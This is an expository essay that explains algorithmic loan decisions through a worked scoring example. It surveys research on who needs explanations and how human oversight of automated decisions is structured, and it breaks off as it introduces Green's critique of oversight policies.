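# Who oversees algorithmic decisions and their explanations: developers, experts, institutions, auditors, regulators and the public

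## What an explanation of an algorithmic decision is

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or substantially shapes. A bank whose software refuses loans without human involvement makes algorithmic decisions, and so does a welfare office whose caseworkers start from a risk score and rarely depart from it. Such systems are common in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI. *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making.

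In this field, "explanation" can mean an account of why a system gave a particular output or an account of how people built and used the system. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, use the first, narrower sense. They define an explanation as a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker got from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. They point out that someone asking about a decision usually wants the reasons for that one outcome. They expect a useful explanation to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently.

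### The loan example

A lender scores each applicant with this formula:

score = 20 + 1.5 × income − 2 × debt − 10 × late payments

Yearly income and debt are in thousands of euros. The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant earns 32,000 euros, owes 7,000 and has one late payment on record. The applicant's score is 20 + 48 − 14 − 10 = 44, six points below the threshold, so the lender refuses the loan.

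Anyone with the formula can redo the sum, but it supports several explanations of the refusal, which differ on what mattered most.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. Dividing up a score of 44 requires something to compare it with, commonly the average applicant. Here the average applicant earns 36,000 euros, owes 5,000 and has 0.2 late payments, which gives a score of 62. The refused applicant's score is 18 points lower.

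| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Weight × difference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 32 | 36 | 1.5 × (−4) | −6 |
| Debt (thousand euros) | 7 | 5 | −2 × 2 | −4 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0.2 | −10 × 0.8 | −8 |
| Total | | | | −18 |

The arithmetic in the table is standard. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced an attribution method called SHAP. For a linear formula like this one, SHAP reduces to weight times (value minus average), provided the inputs vary independently of one another. American credit regulation contains a very similar method. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), one way the official notes allow lenders to pick the reasons for a refusal is to name the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for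 all applicants. This lender would list late payments first, then income, then debt.

The shares depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If the comparison were with someone who also earns 32,000 euros, income's share would be zero, even though the formula and the refusal would be the same. The average applicant also scores well above the pass mark, so the shares divide an 18-point gap when the applicant needed only six points. Raising income to the average would have brought the score to exactly 50, while cutting debt to the average would have brought it to 48, still a refusal. The average also includes a fifth of a late payment, which no real applicant can have.

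### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this kind of explanation and gave the example of a lender that refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000, if every other input stayed the same.

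In the running example, the applicant is six points short. Each thousand euros of debt lowers the score by two points, so repaying 3,000 euros would have been enough. Each thousand euros of income adds 1.5 points, so an income of 36,000 euros would also have been enough. Repaying 1,500 euros and earning 2,000 more would have worked too, since each change adds three points. With no late payment on record, the score would have been 54.

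To choose which of these the lender should give, Wachter and colleagues borrow from philosophy the idea of the closest possible world, meaning the smallest change that yields the better outcome. They leave open how to measure the size of a change. In euros, 3,000 is less than 4,000, but the debt has to be repaid only once, while the extra income has to arrive every year. They suggest giving several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change.

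The applicant can't change the late payment, so it is useless as advice, but it could still be the most valuable item on the list. If the payment arrived on time and someone recorded it wrongly, the correct score was 54 and the refusal was a mistake. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, and a single counterfactual may help with only one of these. "Repay 3,000 euros" assumes that the refusal was correct, and an applicant who hears only that does not learn that the lender counts late payments.

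A counterfactual can also show why similar cases had different outcomes. For example, a neighbour with the same income and debt but a clean payment record scores 54 and gets the loan.

### Rules

A rule account states the general condition for approval. The loan formula can be rearranged to give a minimum income of 20,000 euros, plus about 1,333 for every 1,000 euros of debt and about 6,667 for every late payment. For this applicant the minimum is 36,000, which matches the counterfactual. Anyone who has the rule can work out a result before applying, and two applicants can check that the lender treated them alike. But lenders have reasons to withhold the rule, since publishing it may reveal a trade secret or help people game the system.

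Some systems consist only of short rules. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a machine-learned list of three if-then rules that uses only a person's age and number of past crimes. It predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that takes more than 130 factors. Such a model needs no separate explanation because people can read the rules themselves.

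### Process accounts

Nothing so far explains why a late payment lowers the score by ten points, or why the pass mark is 50. People set those numbers, directly or through the data they chose. If they had set the penalty at four points, the applicant would have scored exactly 50 and received the loan. The applicant would also have received it if they had kept the ten-point penalty but set the pass mark at 44.

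*Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021) summarises guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance separates outcome-based explanations, which clarify one result, from process-based explanations, which give evidence that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system. A process-based explanation covers who built the system, with what data, and who checks it. The guidance sorts the content of both kinds into six types: the rationale of the decision, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact.

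A process account of the loan decision would identify the company that built the formula, the past loans it used to derive the weights, who chose the pass mark, and who compares predictions with actual defaults. It would also include a contact for a human review. The applicant cannot work out any of this from the formula. Outsiders would find some of it hard to verify, such as a claim that someone tests the system for unfair treatment.

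### When nobody can read the formula

Every outcome explanation above came from three weights and simple arithmetic. Many real models are far too complex for that, because their inputs affect one another's influence and they can have millions of internal quantities. Lundberg and Lee write that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs an "explanation model", a simpler approximation that people can interpret. Software usually computes the explanation afterwards.

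SHAP starts from the average prediction and brings in the person's actual inputs one at a time, recording how far each one moves the prediction. The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender deducted points for late payments only from people who owe more than 6,000 euros. Most or all of the deduction would then be attributed to whichever input came in last, debt or late payments. SHAP therefore averages each input's effect over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division meets three conditions: the shares add up to the actual prediction, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input count for more.

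The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added, because three inputs form eight combinations and thirty form more than a billion. So the software works from a sample of combinations, and it often treats inputs such as income and debt as independent when they may well be correlated. The resulting shares are estimates, and much of the financial industry relies on them. Stephenson Harwood reports that 81% of the firms in the UK survey that used AI applied some explanation method, and that the most popular were rankings of features by importance and Shapley values, which SHAP estimates.

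A program can find a counterfactual without anyone understanding how the model works internally. It changes an applicant's inputs, runs the model again and checks whether the decision changes. A counterfactual found this way is true of the model, although the search may have missed an easier change.

Rudin objects to explaining complex models after the fact, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so any explanation worth computing must be wrong somewhere. Developers have to test an explanation's fidelity, which is how closely it matches the model. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin prefers models simple enough to read, and disputes the belief that they are less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from being able to interpret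 the results and repair the data.

Lundberg and Lee start from the contrary premise, that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. The two claims cover fewer of the same cases than they seem to, because Rudin's is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as a loan file. A lender who says that only an unreadable model is accurate enough should probably have to show how it compares with a readable one.

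### Why an explanation is not yet accountability

The lender could give the applicant the attribution, the counterfactuals, the rule and the process account. The applicant would then understand the refusal but still not have a loan. If the late payment was recorded in error, someone must be able to hold the lender accountable for it.

That further element is accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), whose definition much of this literature uses, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The exchange usually has three stages: information, questioning and judgement. In the loan case, the lender is an actor, and a court or a financial regulator could be the forum.

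Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency. A forum may need published information, but publishing it does not guarantee that any particular body will examine it. He also excludes accounts that the actor is free to withhold. Whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions is disputed. Bovens holds that it does, since otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. The consequences need not be fines, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective in getting a wrong put right.

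In *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, Wieringa (2020) applied this scheme to algorithms in a review that collected 242 articles and concentrated on 93. Wieringa finds that most technical work on explanation aims to make a system's workings visible. A person who can see the workings still does not know why anyone wanted the system or judged it good enough, so somebody has to justify those choices. It is often unclear who must do this, because one company may build the system, a manager in another organisation may decide on its error rates, and an employee may apply it to a particular case.

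The forum can also be missing. When only developers use explanations, O'Shaughnessy notes, the same firm supplies the information, judges it and decides what to do about it. A forum can also exist formally but be unable to understand what it receives. Kemper and Kolkman argue in *Transparent to whom* that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. For example, if the lender sent its formula to a complaints office where no one could redo the calculation, the office could hardly question the result.

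Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, finds a gap in Bovens's definition of accountability, which describes settled arrangements where both sides accept that the actor owes an explanation. A company may deny that it owes one, but it would be odd to conclude that it is therefore not accountable. Johnson treats accountability as a social practice, which public demands can help to create, and regards the practice for algorithms as unfinished, with its actors, forums and norms not yet settled. Several forums may be entitled to an account from the same lender, and Wieringa observes that each needs a different kind of explanation and justification.

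## Listing the people involved and what each needs to know

If every forum needs its own kind of account, the lender has to know who will receive an explanation before anyone designs it. Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, complain that researchers often invent a method and then look for people who could use it. They propose listing the people first, then each person's goal, then the question an explanation must answer for them, and choosing a method last.

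In their worked case, Portugal's national employment agency used a system that rated unemployed people as at low, medium or high risk of staying out of work for a year or more. Job counsellors used the ratings to assign training and other help, and they saw the SHAP factors that had pushed each rating up or down. Policy officials got a bias audit. Nobody planned an explanation for the unemployed people. Someone rated low-risk might well have wanted one, since they might think the rating wrong and it could keep them from getting the more useful help. The explanations counsellors saw made them more confident in their decisions but also made those decisions somewhat worse.

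### Starting from roles

The most practical scheme for a first list is the set of six roles in *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018). Creators own or build the system. Operators feed it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make the decisions. Decision subjects are the people the decisions affect, while data subjects are the people whose personal data trained the system. Examiners audit or investigate it.

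Tomsett and colleagues apply these roles to a loan. They count customer-facing staff only as operators, because senior employees have already settled how a score becomes a decision and the staff just pass on the result. In the running example, the manager who set the pass mark at 50 is the executor and the loan officer is only an operator, so an explanation of the score that only the officer sees reaches someone who can't change the decision. Officers with the same job title would also be executors if the lender let them depart from the score.

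*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), by much the same team, sorts people by motive. Developers want to test and debug. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work. "Ethicists", a group that includes lawyers, journalists and politicians, want assurance of fairness and accountability, and users want to decide whether to act on an output. These different motives help to explain why the literature has no agreed definition of an explanation, especially as users write very little of it. The list is too coarse for a lender. In the paper's insurance example, the employee who runs the tool, the company director and the clients are all "users", though a client whom the insurer turns away and the director who approved the tool want quite different things.

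Preece and colleagues also ask whether one layered explanation could serve everyone. The bottom layer would trace the model's workings, the middle one would justify the output in terms people recognise, and the top one would give assurance about the system's overall behaviour. For the loan, these could be the sum that gives 44, the statement that the late payment counted most, and evidence that the lender treats similar applicants alike. Each person would open the layers they need. This would keep the lender from writing contradictory accounts, but somebody would still have to work out who needs which layer.

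McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) give a longer list in *Artificial intelligence explainability*. Because they write about safety, their eight classes include insurers, accident investigators and the courts. More usefully, they also consider when people need explanations. A regulator needs an account of the whole model before deciding whether to approve a system. An expert needs an explanation of a single prediction when deciding whether to follow it, and a person challenging that prediction needs one afterwards.

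### Starting from wants or knowledge

For *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021), Langer, Oster and colleagues searched more than 100 publications and extracted 29 desires that explanations are supposed to serve, including accuracy, fairness, informed consent and ease of finding bugs. They assigned each desire to one or more of five classes of people: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) still uses these classes to discuss the EU AI Act.

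The links between desires and the people said to hold them are weaker than a table makes them look. Where a publication did not say who held a desire, Langer and colleagues decided by what they call "mostly common-sense" judgement. They also note that most of the publications only claim that explanations help, without testing it. A lender that copies the mapping is therefore starting from educated guesses, which is reasonable if someone checks them. The lender could check them with the measures of understanding that Langer and colleagues describe, such as asking people to predict the model's output for a given profile. For example, it could hand an officer a file and ask what happens to the score if the debt falls by 1,000 euros. An officer who understood the explanation would be able to say that the score rises by two points.

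Their paper also distinguishes between two ways of satisfying a desire. A regulator who understands the loan formula may be able to tell whether it is fair, but someone has to change the formula to make it fairer. This is a good reason to record what each person can do as well as what they want to know.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proposes describing people by three kinds of knowledge instead of by job title: formal (theory from study), instrumental (skill with tools) and personal (lived experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the field the data comes from, or the wider social setting. The paper classifies people's needs separately, starting with two long-term goals, understanding and trust. Below these are seven objectives, such as debugging a model, justifying an action or contesting a decision, and below those a set of concrete tasks.

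The separation is useful in the case of the late payment. If someone recorded the payment wrongly, the applicant may be the only person who knows it, yet most lists assign debugging to the developer. The applicant has no formal knowledge of machine learning but does have the personal knowledge needed to correct the record. Suresh and colleagues also use lending to argue that an account of the model and its data may be incomplete unless it explains how the data came to look as it does, for example through redlining, the American practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, often along racial lines.

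Of the 58 papers coded with this scheme, 21 dealt with debugging or improving a model and 21 with justifying actions. Only seven dealt with contesting a decision and six with finding out how a system uses one's data, and those mostly argued that the need exists without building anything to meet it. The sample stops around 2020, so the exact balance may have shifted.

Suresh and colleagues deliberately left persuading the user out of their scheme because they regard it as a goal the company imposes on the user. But Langer and colleagues list acceptance of the system as a central desire of deployers. A lender making its own list should separate its wish for acceptance from what its loan officers need to know, because an explanation that makes them comfortable with a score could easily make them worse at spotting a wrong one.

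It is hard to infer people's authority from their knowledge and goals, though. Two people may know the same things and both want to change the pass mark, but only one may have the power to do so. It seems best to identify people and their powers by role, then use what they know to choose the wording and form of each explanation.

### What people say when someone asks them

Few studies have checked these schemes with the people concerned. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems, for 23 minutes on average. Only about half wanted explanations, and better ones than they were getting, although the researchers had expected everyone to. Some had no interest in how the system worked, while others wanted more technical detail than designers assume they can handle.

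Many of them wanted access to people. They learned how a system worked by sitting next to a developer, calling a trusted engineer or finding someone through a professional network. They also liked to try different inputs and watch what the system did, and they asked about the data more often than about the model's inner workings. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) finds the same interest in data across several earlier studies, including how each input was measured and what values it can take. An officer who sees that late payments lowered the applicant's score by eight points relative to the average may still need to know whether "late" means one day or thirty.

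All but two of the 18 people had worked in more than one role, and they talked about other people's needs more often than their own. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that no one form of explanation should be tied to one group. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, likewise found that model builders, breakers and consumers in industry negotiate what counts as interpretable across their roles.

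Overlapping roles cause less trouble for these lists if the lender fills in the roles first and adds names afterwards. A loan officer who also tests new versions of the formula then appears twice, with a different question for each role. The lists do tend to miss that the officer has to pass the explanation on to the applicant, so it has to be one the officer can retell accurately.

The sample also limits the finding. All 18 participants were mid-career or senior, all had postgraduate degrees, and Hoffman and colleagues chose them for their experience with such systems. People like this tend to hold several roles and can ask an engineer when they have questions. Their indifference to explanations is very weak evidence of what someone who has just been refused a loan would want. Even so, *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) calls this the most directly relevant work on what stakeholders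 need, which suggests the evidence is thin.

In a larger study covering more jobs, *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 people in and around 10 private organisations, including lawyers, product managers, designers and end users. All of them built or used large language models, so the details may not carry over to credit scoring. In these early results, 53% mentioned needing to know the design decisions behind the model, and 47% mentioned needing the system's rationale for an output. Only 20% mentioned explanations in terms of the model's input and other information it used, the kind of explanation closest to what attribution methods provide.

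However, interviews can miss some of what people need to know. Several people who deployed these systems admitted that they did not know what harms AI could cause, so they could not ask about them. Quality assessors said they needed to know who the customers and end users were to test for social bias, but had no way of finding out in their role. Balayn and colleagues conclude that stated needs alone are not enough to set disclosure duties. They also advise researchers to ask people about their work without mentioning explainability, because developers then brought up needs they had not connected with the word.

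*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) is closer to the lender's situation and draws on 20 interviews held between April and November 2025. The interviewers asked about each person's role, what explanations accompanied the systems they worked with, and whether explanations mattered more for some tasks. A lender could put those questions to its own staff, but it would still have to find applicants.

### Where the law picks the recipient

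For a lender, the law sets some entries on the list. O'Shaughnessy describes five ways policy uses transparency, each with a different audience. American credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Congress wanted people to be able to fix errors and improve their credit, and expected that having to give reasons would make lenders discriminate less. According to the official notes, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

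American bank regulators address their guidance to banks' own staff and ask for "effective challenge", meaning criticism of models by independent people with enough influence to get the models changed. A 2021 Colorado law requires insurers to explain to the state regulator how they use outside consumer data, though that regulator oversees hundreds of insurers and probably lacks the staff to assess technical explanations. A 2022 European liability proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence to people claiming harm. In 2019, Idaho opened the records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection, mainly for the benefit of defence lawyers, researchers and watchdogs.

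O'Shaughnessy recommends that any rule calling for "explainable" systems name the audience for the explanation. Otherwise, a lender, for example, can't tell whether to write a letter to the applicant or open its records to an auditor.

### Filling in the table

The procedure records, for each role, what question the person has, what they can do, what information would help them and in what form, and how much time they have. In the loan example, the lender lets officers refer a case upwards but not approve it themselves. The times are assumptions.

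| Person | Question | Action open to them | Content and form | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where does the formula predict badly? | Change the weights or the data | Formula, past loans and error rates, as working files | Weeks, before launch and at each revision |
| Loan officer (domain expert) | Does 44 fit what I know of this applicant? | Check the file, refer the case upwards | Shares of −6, −4 and −8, the source of each input and known weak spots, on one screen | Minutes, before the refusal goes out |
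| Credit manager (deploying institution) | Is 50 the right pass mark? | Move the mark, suspend the system | Approvals and defaults at several pass marks, in a short report | Days, at each regular review |
| Applicant (affected person) | Why did the lender refuse me, and is my record right? | Correct the record, ask for a review, repay 3,000 euros and reapply | The late payment with its date and source, ways to reach 50 and a named contact, in a plain letter | Weeks, after the refusal |
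| Past borrower (data subject) | Did my loan help set the weights? | Ask for access or deletion | Which data, from where, and what deletion would change, in a public notice and on request | Open-ended |
| Auditor | Do similar applicants get similar results? | Run tests, report failures | Stored decisions, documentation and a working copy of the formula | Weeks, before launch or at intervals |
| Regulator or court | Did the lender follow the law? | Demand evidence, order a remedy | The case as it stood on the day, with the reasons for the weights and pass mark | Months, usually after a complaint |
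| Consumer advice group | Does the lender refuse some groups more often? | Help people complain, publish findings | Refusal rates by group, in a public report | Open-ended |

An empty cell in the action column may mean that the person is not an overseer. If officers could not even refer a case to someone more senior, they could only repeat the shares on their screen to others, and the lender could hardly count them as overseers. Where in the process people should have that power is a separate decision.

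The need listed in the auditor's row is also harder to meet than it seems. Tomsett and colleagues point out that someone investigating a past decision needs the system to respond as it did at the time. A lender using a formula with three weights only has to keep each old version, but a model that updates itself continuously is much harder to preserve.

The table lists an advice group rather than "society" because "society" is too broad. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) criticises an earlier scheme for including a class of that name, which could cover everybody. It is possible to find out how much time an advice group has and what it can do with a report, but not for society as a whole.

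### Finding the people the list has missed

Past borrowers are easy to overlook because they never see a score. Tracing each number in the system back to its source shows their role. The ten-point penalty for a late payment, for example, came from their old loans. Some may have borrowed from other firms and never applied to this one. Tomsett and colleagues think that a lending system's data subjects probably include most people who use financial services, and that these people may not know it.

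An attribution or a counterfactual is no use to them, since there is no decision about them to explain. They need a process account, which should state accurately what deleting a record does. If a system compares each applicant directly with stored past cases, deleting a case takes effect at once. The loan formula keeps only its weights, so a deleted record still influences refusals until the developer recalculates those weights.

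Working backwards from the data will miss some people, so another check is to ask, for each objective, who else might have it. Suresh and colleagues do this for the objective of contesting a decision and identify lawyers, judges and activists as well as the affected person. The lender should repeat this check when the system goes live, because the range of people involved grows considerably between development and deployment (*Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025).

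McDermid and colleagues also count the people a prediction system excludes as directly affected by it. For example, the lender's online form might turn away anyone without a credit history before it calculates a score. Software that explains scores can't explain those refusals, so the lender has to record the reason when the form turns someone away.

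## Deciding where in the process people should oversee

Everyone listed in the lender's table can do something about a bad decision, but at different points in the process, from the loan officer before the letter goes out to a court months later. Human oversight means assigning people to monitor a system and intervene to reduce harm, and the lender has to choose which of these points to assign them to.

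### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The usual terms for this choice come from the 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal article on the EU AI Act, explains the three models they describe. With a human in the loop, the process can't finish until a person acts, so the software would work out the score of 44 and an officer would decide to refuse. With a human on the loop, the software sends the refusals itself while someone monitors it and can step in. A human in command decides whether, when and how to use the system at all. In Principle assumes that people in command look only at overall results. If software decided on pay rises, for example, they would check that the rises as a whole respected some level of parity, without examining any individual's rise.

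A person in the loop can stop a mistake about one applicant before it does harm. A loan officer might know, for instance, that the bank reporting a late payment had a computer failure that month. But according to *In Principle*, requiring real human awareness of each output would slow many systems and perhaps halt some. A lender that can't accept the delay will be tempted to keep the approval step but cut the time for thinking. This problem came up early in the debate about automated weapons. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, critics thought that merely requiring an operator in the "kill chain" was far too loose a rule, because operators have little time, see only part of the situation and tend to accept what the machine proposes.

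Someone on the loop can oversee many more cases, since most need no action. However, any error they miss takes effect, and watching a system that is nearly always right soon becomes dull.

People in command can remove the cause of a whole class of errors. If the ten-point penalty is too harsh, they can have the developer change it, or they can drop the formula (proposals for "society in the loop" would give the public a say in such choices). But nobody in command opens the applicant's file, so a wrongly recorded late payment would stay there unless the applicant complained.

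These labels describe only how close a person is to each decision, so an officer who confirms a refusal every ten seconds still counts as being in the loop. The labels don't specify what the person knows, whether they may depart from the score, or what happens after the decision is issued.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, divides overseers by their influence instead. First-degree overseers can influence the original decision, while second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct it afterwards. At Meta, content moderators are first-degree overseers when they decide whether a post stays up, and the Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is a second-degree overseer.

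This test also draws attention to people who never see a case. If the lender automated the whole process, the last human judgement to affect the applicant would be the choice of 50 as the pass mark. Laux proposes deciding case by case whether developers have a duty of oversight for such choices. The argument for that duty is strongest when a system keeps changing in use and the institution deploying it could not oversee it alone.

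### Layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller framework, developed from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It separates the task from the work of overseeing it. The task layer includes the job itself, the AI system, anyone who works with it and the organisation's rules. The oversight layer has its own goals, staff and rules, and often its own software, such as a warning system. A loan officer who uses the score is part of the task layer, and also part of the oversight layer when checking whether the score is fit to use.

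Oversight usually needs at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people deal with individual outputs before they cause harm. In systemic oversight, they review results over days or weeks and change the model, the way staff work or the organisation. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders a model to be retrained on the basis of patient reports.

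Overseers in every layer follow the same cycle. They monitor the task, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and then watch what the intervention did. For the lender, it might look like this:

| Layer and overseer | Monitor | Assess the risk | Decide and intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time: loan officer | Each refusal and the file behind it | Could the late payment be an error? | Hold the letter and refer the case upwards |
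| Systemic: credit manager and developer | Monthly defaults and refusals at each score | Do late payments still predict default as well as the formula assumes? | Change the penalty or the pass mark, or suspend the formula |
| Compliance: compliance officer | Complaints, and refusal rates by group | Might the lender be breaking the law? | Order a correction or stop the system |

An overseer who can't deal with a risk passes it to another layer of oversight. Suppose three officers each refer a disputed late payment to the credit manager, and all three records come from the same bank. Each officer has seen only one odd case, but the manager can see that the bank's data may be at fault.

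Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers gather evidence until they have enough to justify stepping in. The relevant cue has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. If the officer's screen shows "1 late payment" without a date or source, even an attentive officer may lack the evidence to judge it. The officer also has to decide how much evidence is enough. An officer who acts on slight suspicions will catch more errors but also delay more correct decisions. Once the officer decides to act, the intervention has to be within their authority and feasible in the time left.

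The framework's standard for oversight is how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It describes three ways to reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, such as when the formula has to score someone with no credit history. Error detection means noticing that an ordinary-looking output is wrong and deciding whether to override it. Synergy also requires overseers to leave good outputs alone, and to do all this well enough that people and the system together do better than either would alone.

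A lender could meet the middle standard and still end up with more wrong decisions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. Officers find and reverse 30 of them, a respectable rate, but they also reverse 60 refusals that were right. That leaves 80 wrong decisions, up from 50.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, software trained on 1,000 earlier applicants transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor audio leads to transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager oversees individual scores with a tool that warns of bad audio and transcripts. A technician monitors benchmarks across groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether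 the problems others report amount to unfairness.

Writing down the roles and decision thresholds exposed a risk that two formally appointed overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. In the completed template, both the technician and the compliance officers may stop the software, but the instructions leave every intervention to the overseers' own duties and discretion, so it is never clear when one of them has to act. A rule that the technician must switch the software off once transcription errors pass a certain rate would remove much of this doubt.

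Discovering this before anyone was harmed was useful, but the finding is about documentation. Team members filled in the four cases themselves and did not measure whether the resulting arrangements reduce harm.

### What an overseer needs

The lender could assign people to every cell of the table above and still have no effective oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to be effective.

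Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that everyone ignores by default. Loan officers who can refer cases to a credit manager therefore have causal power only if the manager reads the referrals. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on oversight, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This is evidence about how people see their role and doesn't establish how well they perform it.

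Epistemic access means having sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what they would lead to. Explanations of outputs can provide some of the knowledge an overseer needs, but usually not all of it. An officer can see from the shares of −6, −4 and −8 that the late payment is worth checking, but not how often such records are wrong.

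An overseer has self-control if they can choose any available course of action and then carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Such boredom makes self-control a particular problem for people on the loop.

Fitting intentions are the hardest of the four to check. A racist overseer of university admissions could override rankings to move people of colour down. Ordinary conflicts between roles are probably more common. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must both correct unfairness and invite only the best candidates, but can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans has a similar conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight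 of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but notes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three of the four conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A lender therefore can't make an officer morally responsible for a mistaken refusal by putting the officer's name on it. If the officer lacked the power or knowledge to prevent it, responsibility lies with whoever had them, perhaps the manager who set the procedure.

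Requiring overseers to explain their decisions may make them more attentive. But if they have to file a report whenever they override the software, and fear they cannot justify the override, they may stop overriding it.

Each condition can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. Their account is therefore more useful for identifying sham oversight, such as an officer with no power to change anything, than for certifying that an arrangement is adequate.

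### Tracking and tracing

The theory of meaningful human control concerns the whole arrangement of people and machines instead of a single overseer. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed it for the debate on autonomous weapons, building on work on free will. The theory has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with control in engineering, which concerns how well a controller can operate a machine. Tracking depends mainly on whether the machine's behaviour changes when the reasons for it change. The tracing condition requires a link from the system's actions to a person who designed the system or interacts with it, and who has a proper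 moral understanding of it.

Suppose the applicant paid late because the bank's payment system was down. Most people would see that as a reason not to count the late payment, but the formula deducts ten points anyway, so it fails to track that reason. An officer in the loop helps only if the officer learns of the outage and can act on it. The lender could also improve tracking without an officer by having banks mark late payments that were the bank's fault.

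Tracing can fail even when many people are involved. The developer may have derived the penalty from old loans without thinking about whom it would affect. The credit manager may have trusted the developer, and the officer may trust both. Then no one properly understands what the penalty does to applicants.

On this view, a person in the loop is not always necessary for control, and may not be enough. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues that it is not enough for systems that run at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. The theory is less helpful about whose reasons a system should track. The lender's reason to avoid losses can conflict with the applicant's reason to want a fair hearing. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study with physicians, points out that somebody has to establish which norms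 and values the system should follow. Until the lender has done that, it can't tell whether its formula tracks the right reasons.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2021) doubts that human oversight of government algorithms can generally be made to work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials must keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green finds two flaws in these policies.

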